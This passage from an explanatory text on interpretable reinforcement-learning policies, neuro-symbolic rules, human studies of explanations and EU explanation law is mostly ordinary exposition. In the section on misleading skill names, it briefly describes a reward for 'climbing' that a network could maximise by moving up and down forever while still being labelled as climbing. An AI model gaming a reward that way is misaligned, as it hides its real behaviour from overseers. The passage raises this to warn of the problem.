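Unlike a loan refusal, which is a single decision, a robot or a game-playing program makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Researchers call such a system an agent and the rule it uses to choose actions a policy. If the bank used an agent to handle late payments, the agent's policy might be to send a reminder after a week and phone after a month. Most current policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward. People can't read these policies, just as they can't read other neural networks.

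Researchers have made policies readable in three main ways. They have copied a trained network's behaviour into a decision tree or a short program, replaced a network's attention with rules, and used rules or plans to set goals and a network to carry them out.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a neural policy into a decision tree. A tree that only copies recorded games has a problem: one small mistake can take it into situations the network never got into, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

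1. Play the game with the current tree (in the first round, with the network) and record the situations that come up.
2. Add each situation to the training data, along with the action the network would take in it.
3. Draw a sample in which situations where a mistake is costly appear more often, and fit a new tree to it.
4. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation s in the third step is

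weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a,

where V(s) is the future reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is about to pass the paddle, and the best move is worth 10 and the worst 2. The weight is 8. If the ball is moving away and the moves are worth 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, so the urgent situation is 80 times as likely to enter the sample.

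| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees lost little or no reward, but they grew quickly as tasks got harder. An older method that treated all mistakes as equally bad needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly. VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible either, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

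The Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any move through 16 comparisons or fewer, but understanding the whole policy would mean tracking 385 possible end points. For this reason, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes deep trees as not simulatable, in Lipton's sense.

A solver can check a decision tree that is too large for a person to check by hand. Bastani and colleagues expressed a simplified version of Pong and a 31-node tree for playing it as logical formulas, then used a solver to search for a way the tree could lose. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one node to fix this, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

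The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the flaw was only in the copy. The proof also covers only the tree, so a developer can rely on it only if the tree makes the decisions.

### Copying a network into a program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for policies written as short programs. A person first writes a sketch that limits the kinds of programs considered. The search then tries programs that fit the sketch, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps those whose actions are closest to a trained network's.

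They tested the method on a car-racing simulator, TORCS. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors, for engine speed and position on the track. The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The program sets the acceleration to

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

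If the target is 0.44 and the engine has been steady at 0.40, this gives 0.159 + 0.002 + 0 = 0.161. If the engine has just risen from 0.399 to 0.400, the last term subtracts 0.049, which stops the car from overshooting the target. An engineer can follow this, though the only justification for 48.79 is that it made the program drive well. Verma and colleagues regard such programs as readable because of how they are built, but did not test this on people.

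The program drove more slowly than the network. On an easy track it took 61.6 seconds per lap, compared with 54.3, and earned 3 per cent less reward. On a harder track, Aalborg, it took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50, and earned 23 per cent less. Without a network to imitate, the search found no program that could finish a race at Aalborg within its 12-hour limit.

The programs' one apparent advantage was that they completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, and trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. Only four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, but those four then completed both unfamiliar tracks used to test drivers trained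 on Aalborg, with faster average laps than the program.

They found something similar in a set of grid puzzles. A simple network that received only a few observations, as the programs did, along with its own last action, scored perfectly on large grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Much of the programs' reputation for coping with new situations therefore seems to come from cautious behaviour and limited inputs, which a network can have too. Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a real advantage on tasks that need a structure such as a stack, which networks find hard to learn. On tasks like racing, the case for a program depends more on whether being able to read and check it justifies the lower reward.

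### Turning attention into rules

*Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (Inala, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combined attention with symbolic rules. Groups of agents had to cross a flat space and reach their goals without colliding. Each agent could observe roughly where the others were, but had to ask them for any other information, such as where they were going. A transformer can handle this by treating the agents like tokens, with attention weights that determine how much each agent uses the others' messages. But softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every agent has to receive a message from every other agent, and real robots may not have enough bandwidth for this.

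The researchers solved this in four steps:

1. They trained a transformer with ordinary attention.
2. They searched for a short program that chooses which agents to ask. The search favoured programs that kept the agents' actions close to the transformer's without overloading any one agent with messages.
3. They set the attention on all other agents to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one.
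4. They retrained the transformer with the program in place.

One program had two rules. Under the first, each agent requests a message from the nearest agent in a direction of at least −1.85 radians. Under the second, it requests one from a random agent at least 3.41 units away, which will be in the other group. Suppose the transformer gives agents A, B, C and D weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program picks B and D. Their weights are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the messages from A and C have no effect on that step.

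An attention map could show that an agent listened to B. The program also shows why, which is that B was the nearest agent in the permitted directions. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to reconstruct such reasons from queries and keys, whereas here the rule determines which agents get any attention. But queries and keys still determine how the weight is split between B and D, and neural networks still generate the messages and select the movements. The rule is also not entirely clear, because its angle condition excludes about a fifth of all directions and the program doesn't explain why it excludes those.

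On two multi-agent tasks, the retrained system performed about as well as the full transformer and had the lowest communication load of the methods compared. On a third task, in which agents had to divide up a set of goals, it did slightly worse than the full transformer, but its loss was still well below the 4.13 for agents that couldn't communicate.

Keeping each agent's largest attention weights worked less well because many agents then asked the same few for information, whereas the random rule spread the requests out. The system also needed the retraining to perform well, so the program describes the retrained system rather than the transformer it was copied from.

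### Plans carried out by a transformer

Rules can also work at a higher level than a network. In *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*, Baheri and Alm (2025) used a symbolic planner to set subgoals and a decision transformer to reach them. Each step in the planner is defined by what it requires and what it achieves. Opening Door 1, for example, requires Key 1. The planner searches for a sequence of steps that leads to the goal and passes them to the transformer one at a time. The transformer then chooses the individual moves by predicting the next action from recent states and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. The system checks whether it has reached each subgoal and makes a new plan if something goes wrong.

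The researchers tested it in small grid worlds where 10 per cent of moves failed at random:

| Task | Planner with transformer | Planner with hand-written controllers |
|---|---|---|
| One key and one door: success | 82% | 81% |
| One key and one door: steps needed | 48 | 45 |
| Several keys, doors and items: success | 62% | 53% |
| Several keys, doors and items: steps needed | 189 | 166 |

The difference on the simple task is well within the variation between runs. The transformer helped on the harder task, although its successful runs took longer. A transformer without a planner almost never succeeded there when 30 per cent of moves failed, while the combined system succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time.

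The plan shows an observer that the agent is moving left to fetch Key 1, but not why it went left instead of up, or why 38 per cent of runs on the harder task failed. Baheri and Alm derived a limit on how much reward the system can lose through errors. If each future step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the limit multiplies a planning error by 10 and an execution error by 100. That is a worst case, but it suggests that a readable plan may not show the errors that lose the most reward.

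### Rules for actions and rules for skills

NUDGE, a system that Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, uses rules for the individual actions as well. One of its rules reads:

right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).

In words, the agent should go right if it doesn't have the key and the key is to its right. An object detector finds the agent and the key, and other functions turn their positions into facts with probabilities, much like neural predicates. To find good rules, NUDGE starts with simple ones, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules that agree best with a trained neural policy. Reinforcement learning then sets the weight of each rule. Because several rules can apply at once, NUDGE can also use gradients to show which facts mattered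 most for an action.

Such policies get long. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game, a submarine has to rescue divers, shoot enemies and surface for air. NUDGE's policy for it has 16 rules with 46 conditions. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, shortened the rules by having them choose between skills instead of actions. Their system, NEXUS, trains a separate neural network for each skill, and a readable "meta-policy" decides at every step which skill to use:

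1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A NEXUS decision takes 3 checks on average, compared with 23.56 for NUDGE, if every path through the rules is equally likely. The comparison favors NEXUS because it counts only the rules. NUDGE's rules cover which way to steer, while NEXUS leaves steering to networks that nobody can read. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and have yet to test whether people understand their agents better.

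They also compared the scores with those of PPO, a standard neural method, and BlendRL, which combines logical rules with a neural policy and switches between them:

| System | What the rules choose | *Seaquest* score | Divers collected | *Kangaroo* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 915 | 6.7 | 550 |
| NUDGE | Every action | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 |
| BlendRL | Actions, when the rules are in control | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 |
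| NEXUS, rules only | The skill | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | Which skills are allowed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 |

NEXUS did better than PPO in both *Seaquest* and *Kangaroo*, so readable rules don't have to reduce performance. BlendRL collected more divers than NEXUS in *Seaquest* and did much better in *Kangaroo*, though its *Seaquest* results varied widely between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL's strength partly to detailed hand-written logic. They also object that when its neural policy is in control, it acts to raise the score without any readable goal.

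When the researchers removed all the enemies from *Seaquest*, PPO's score fell to 0, while the score of the rules-only version of NEXUS rose to 9,417. PPO had learned mainly to shoot enemies for points. The NEXUS rules still sent the submarine to collect divers and surface, which is the goal described in the game's manual.

In the last version in the table, the rules only narrow the options, and the agent picks one using a learned estimate of future reward. This version surfaced in only 70 per cent of the steps in which the rules allowed it, and went after divers in 30 per cent. A reader who knows the rules can list the agent's possible next actions but often can't predict which one it will take.

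### Misread objects and misleading skill names

Readable rules depend on correct facts about the world. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the image, and NEXUS received the objects in each game directly. When Emunds and colleagues hid 10 per cent of new detections and added small errors to the rest during testing, all the methods did significantly worse in *Seaquest* but, oddly, better in *Kangaroo*. NEXUS did only slightly worse in *Seaquest* when it had also trained with these errors, so such training can make its skills more robust.

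The name of a skill can also be misleading, because it describes what the developers wanted the network to learn. NEXUS trains each skill with its own reward, and GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the rewards for the Atari games. Its draft for climbing in *Kangaroo* gave 0.1 points whenever the kangaroo was higher than a moment before, with no penalty for coming down. A network could have maximised this reward by going up and down forever, and the skill would still have appeared in the meta-policy as climbing. Emunds and colleagues revised the drafts by hand before using them. Anyone relying on the meta-policy would also need to check the rewards and watch what the skills do.

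The same applies to the bank's agent for late payments. Its plan might be to ask the customer about hardship and then offer lower instalments, with a language model writing the letters. If a letter instead pressed her to pay immediately, the plan would show which step the letter belonged to, but not why the model wrote it that way.

### Safety filters

Filters that block rule-breaking outputs can also restrict an agent's actions, and researchers then call them shields. Suppose a delivery robot's network gives a probability of 0.7 to going forward, 0.2 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right. The shield calculates that going forward would hit a pedestrian and blocks it, so the robot turns left. As with other filters, the record explains only what the shield blocked, not why the network gave left a higher probability than right. When the shield blocks nothing, its record shows only that the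 chosen action was allowed.

Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can also work during training, when an agent learning by trial and error might otherwise hurt someone. The shield's guarantee depends on perception and on assumptions about how the environment behaves. Checking further ahead can take far more computation.

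## What people can do with attention maps and rule traces

Most of the experiments described so far compare an explanation with a model by erasing a word, suppressing a feature or correcting a symbol and seeing what the model does. Only studies with people can show whether a loan officer makes better decisions with a heatmap than without one, or whether an applicant can use a rule trace to get a wrong refusal overturned.

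### Three measures

Simulation measures how well people can predict a model's output. A researcher might show loan officers some of the model's decisions with explanations, then ask what the model would decide about new applicants. A second group does the same task without the explanations. This comparison is needed because if the model refuses 80 per cent of applicants, an officer who always guesses "refuse" will score 80 per cent without understanding the model.

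Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose officers review 100 recommendations to approve or refuse. Without highlights, they accept 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 90 and 70 per cent. The table adds the good advice they accept to the bad advice they reject:

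| Correct decisions | Model right in 80 cases | Model right in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 64 + 10 = 74 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| With highlights | 72 + 6 = 78 | 45 + 15 = 60 |

The highlights only make the officers more likely to accept the model's answers, which helps when the model is usually right and hurts when it is often wrong. Even when the model is usually right, the officers catch 6 of its 20 errors instead of 10, and a study that reported only overall accuracy would not show this. Some researchers therefore also record when people change their minds. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied these changes alongside trust.

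Contestability is the ability of the person affected by a decision to find a mistake in it and get the decision changed. An experiment could plant errors in some refusals, such as listing another customer's overdue account, and count how many people find them and get them corrected. It would also need refusals without errors, to show whether the explanation helps people tell which refusals contain mistakes.

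Results on these measures are hard to combine. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and called for common frameworks so that researchers could build on one another's results.

### Highlighted text

Highlights save time more reliably than they improve decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), good highlights cut the time paid online workers took to make a decision by 44 per cent, but did not necessarily make them more accurate. Bad highlights had negative effects.

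*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that a language model adds to the question and to its own reasoning to show which facts it is using. People had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was correct. With highlights, they were about 15 seconds faster but also more inclined to believe the answer. The researchers point out that language models are right more often than wrong, as in the table's first column. A bank that wants its officers to catch the model's rare mistakes would still have reason to worry about this added trust.

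People's opinions of highlights are a poor guide to whether they help. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), most participants in every group that saw highlights found them helpful, but their performance on the task contradicted this for two of the methods: SHAP, which scores each word's influence on the output, and BERTSum, a summarisation model.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reports a study in which participants judged statements about confidentiality agreements with help from a language model and either highlights or influential examples. About 49 per cent of their comments described using the highlights to find the relevant clauses. One person leaned towards the model's answer because it had highlighted the right area. Another 10 per cent of comments concerned irrelevant or misleading material, which led one participant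 to overrule the model. An odd highlight can therefore warn people of a mistake, but only if the model's mistakes tend to come with odd highlights, and a model can also find the right clause and misread it.

The highlights in the contract study came from gradients, and those in *HoT* came from the model's own writing, so both are only indirect evidence about attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues did show attention maps to three students, who failed to notice that a manipulated model relied on gender.

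### Heatmaps in medical images

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a test of whether an "attention heatmap" helps radiologists classify BI-RADS 4 breast findings, which are suspicious enough that doctors usually consider a biopsy. The heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, and they rated it the least useful form of help. The heatmap and the algorithm's certainty together improved accuracy by 2.8 per cent (p = 0.045). Certainty also had the most influence on whether radiologists changed a diagnosis, so it may account for most of the gain.

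The radiologists found the map unintuitive because it was brightest around the edge of the tumour, while they concentrated on features of the lesion itself. The map may still have been faithful, since a model can use the edge even if doctors don't. Very few people seem to have taken part. The study reports a correlation of 0.98 between neuroticism and the number of changed diagnoses, with a p-value of 0.02, and a correlation that strong would have that p-value if there were four readers.

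*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without a heatmap and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read the images about 25 per cent faster. But they always had the heatmap on the second reading, and no comparison group read the images twice without it, so familiarity with the images could explain part of both improvements. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, so the study did not test attention weights either.

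Test conditions can matter as much as the explanation. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed X-ray images one at a time on their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image until the end of the examination. They were less accurate than expected, and the researchers note that radiographers in a clinic would have better screens and would look at all the images together.

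Heatmaps have a clearer effect on trust, though results vary. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covered seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with significantly higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the studies, about 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that highlighted regions had increased their trust, and about 10 per cent disagreed. These findings don't establish that the doctors made better diagnoses. If a heatmap increases trust in a bad model as much as in a good one, it makes doctors more likely to accept the bad model's mistakes.

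### Rules, concepts and proofs

In controlled experiments, people have had more trouble using readable rules than the rules' reputation suggests. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules and asked them to work out what the rules would recommend, check a suggested answer, or say whether changing an input would change whether that answer was correct. Defining new concepts affected performance more than repeating the same input in several rules did.

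Suppose the bank shortens its rules by writing "refuse if overextended" and defining "overextended" on another line. The rule looks simpler, but the applicant has to find the definition and keep it in mind. Counting rules or checks, as Emunds and colleagues did to compare their game-playing agents, therefore only partly measures how hard a policy is to follow.

People may miss a model's mistakes even when they can simulate the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. The models used either two or eight features of the apartment but gave the same predictions.

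People who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload. The formula was a weighted sum, like the final step of a concept bottleneck, so a loan officer who has to check a list of concept scores against a long application could have the same problem.

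Having too many concepts seems to seriously limit how useful an explanation is. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found that explanations of image classifiers became much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts, whereas existing methods used hundreds or even thousands. A concept bottleneck may therefore have to use fewer concepts than the model needs. It also matters whether loan officers correct the right concepts, which only a study with people can show.

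Evidence on formal proofs is more limited. In the study of translations into Lean, one of three human reviewers gave full marks to a false statement, which suggests that even readers with relevant training can miss errors in formal text. But the review had no comparison group and did not test whether a proof trace improves anyone's decisions.

### What neuro-symbolic papers measure

The gap is wide across neuro-symbolic research. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker systematically reviewed 54 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022, including only those that had trustworthiness as a central aim and gave symbols an active part in the system. All but two focused on interpretability, so one might expect them to test it on people.

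Michel--Delétie and Sarker's review cites only five papers with user studies. These cover a classifier that generates rules, medical diagnosis through dialogue, explanations of an agent's choices, the spread of fake news, and missing links in a knowledge graph (a network of facts). None of the five is among the review's 16 papers on methods that learn rules or decision trees, although the review discusses those 16 only briefly. By the review's descriptions, none of the five gives people a formal proof to read either.

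Papers also rarely assess how well an explanation matches the system's actual decision-making. Of the 34 systems that Michel--Delétie and Sarker classified in detail, 24 were explainable by design and 8 relied on explanations produced after or alongside the decision. Even when a system is explainable by design, researchers usually judge for themselves whether the result is interpretable, although many of the same papers measure accuracy and report record results.

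The review covers only two years of papers, selected partly by keywords in their titles. However, Stan and colleagues, whose larger review runs to mid-2025, also describe studies with human participants as scarce. They recommend including users or auditors when evaluating any system meant for high-stakes decisions.

### The case for a glass box

Some researchers want symbolic systems mainly for auditors. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, argue that current standards mostly check whether a company has procedures for managing risk, and don't check whether a particular decision was correct. They propose "glass box" systems with three capabilities:

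- Verification is the ability to prove that the system obeys a stated rule.
- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the reasoning that led to a decision.
- Correction is the ability to fix an error without retraining the whole model.

With access to the rules behind the bank's decisions, an auditor could prove that no applicant with a clean record is refused, look up the rule behind any disputed case, and change a faulty threshold the same day. Guo and colleagues also require the explanation to be faithful.

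But all three are capabilities of the system, and an auditor may not be able to use them. For example, an auditor with a log of a million decisions would not find a reasoning shortcut without comparing the logged symbols with the original applications. A study could measure how many planted errors auditors find with the log and without it.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, proposes a standard for evaluating AI in general. It places systems on four scales, for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The interfacing scale, the closest of the four to interpretability, runs from a network's internal vectors at the lower end to symbols with an exact formal meaning at the upper end. Attention patterns are near the lower end, as "weakly structured" representations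 that have some organisation but no defined meaning.

Chiatti and colleagues usefully distinguish the information people can give a system from the information they can get from it. A mathematician can give AlphaProof a new lemma (an intermediate result), but AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a lemma of its own.

The scales are qualitative, and the proposal includes no test with users. On the interfacing scale, a thousand-line rule set would rank above a simple diagram because the rules have a more exact meaning. The experiments on rules and concepts give little reason to think people would do better with the rule set than with the diagram. The scales are better suited to describing a design than to judging how well an explanation works.

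### What European law asks for

The Austrian phone customer's case shows how an explanation can fail outside a laboratory. According to the judgment published by the free legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". It also gave her a score and other information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the actual profiling had treated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian court worried that a right to information would be worthless if a company could supply false information that nobody could check.

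That court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, but it did not require companies to hand over everything on the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the ruling as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog. The court suggested that a company might tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27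 February 2025* explains that if the explanation involves trade secrets, a court or data-protection authority can examine them in private.

Here is how the bank's two explanations would compare:

| What the applicant needs to know | Attention heatmap | Rule trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the system used | Shows where some heads attended, which may differ from what the decision depended on | Names the facts in the rule, but not the words a network used to infer them |
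| How the system used the data | Does not show whether a word helped or hurt | States the condition and its result |
| What would have changed the result | Gives no answer | Gives an answer if the bank reruns the rules with different facts |
| What she can dispute | Very little | Each stated fact |

A heatmap alone would almost certainly not be enough. The rule trace is much better, but it may not show every reason for a refusal. In the lending model with several conditions for refusal, the applicant might disprove the one the bank showed her and still meet another. The bank has to check all the conditions to tell her what would have changed the result.

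She also can't tell from the trace whether the bank's system really used that rule. Stan and colleagues recommend recording, for each decision, the rules that applied, the time and the version of the model. An authority could compare this record with the explanation she received. Guo and colleagues call approximate explanations legally insufficient in high-stakes settings. The ruling supports them by requiring the procedure "actually applied", but not every step. A complete trace hundreds of lines long could fail the requirement to be concise and intelligible.

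This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation and covers automated decisions. A bank can't necessarily avoid it by buying a score from another company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA means that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation uses a listed high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other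 EU law doesn't already provide it.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act against a lender before 2 December 2027. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation published that year on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk and the main duties for such systems. Systems already on the market by that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so an applicant refused by an older system might have to rely on data-protection law even in 2028.

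Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as in development.

Neither a heatmap nor a rule trace would satisfy Article 86 by itself, because neither describes the system's role in the decision. The applicant would also need to know whether the loan officer read her page or simply accepted the model's recommendation.
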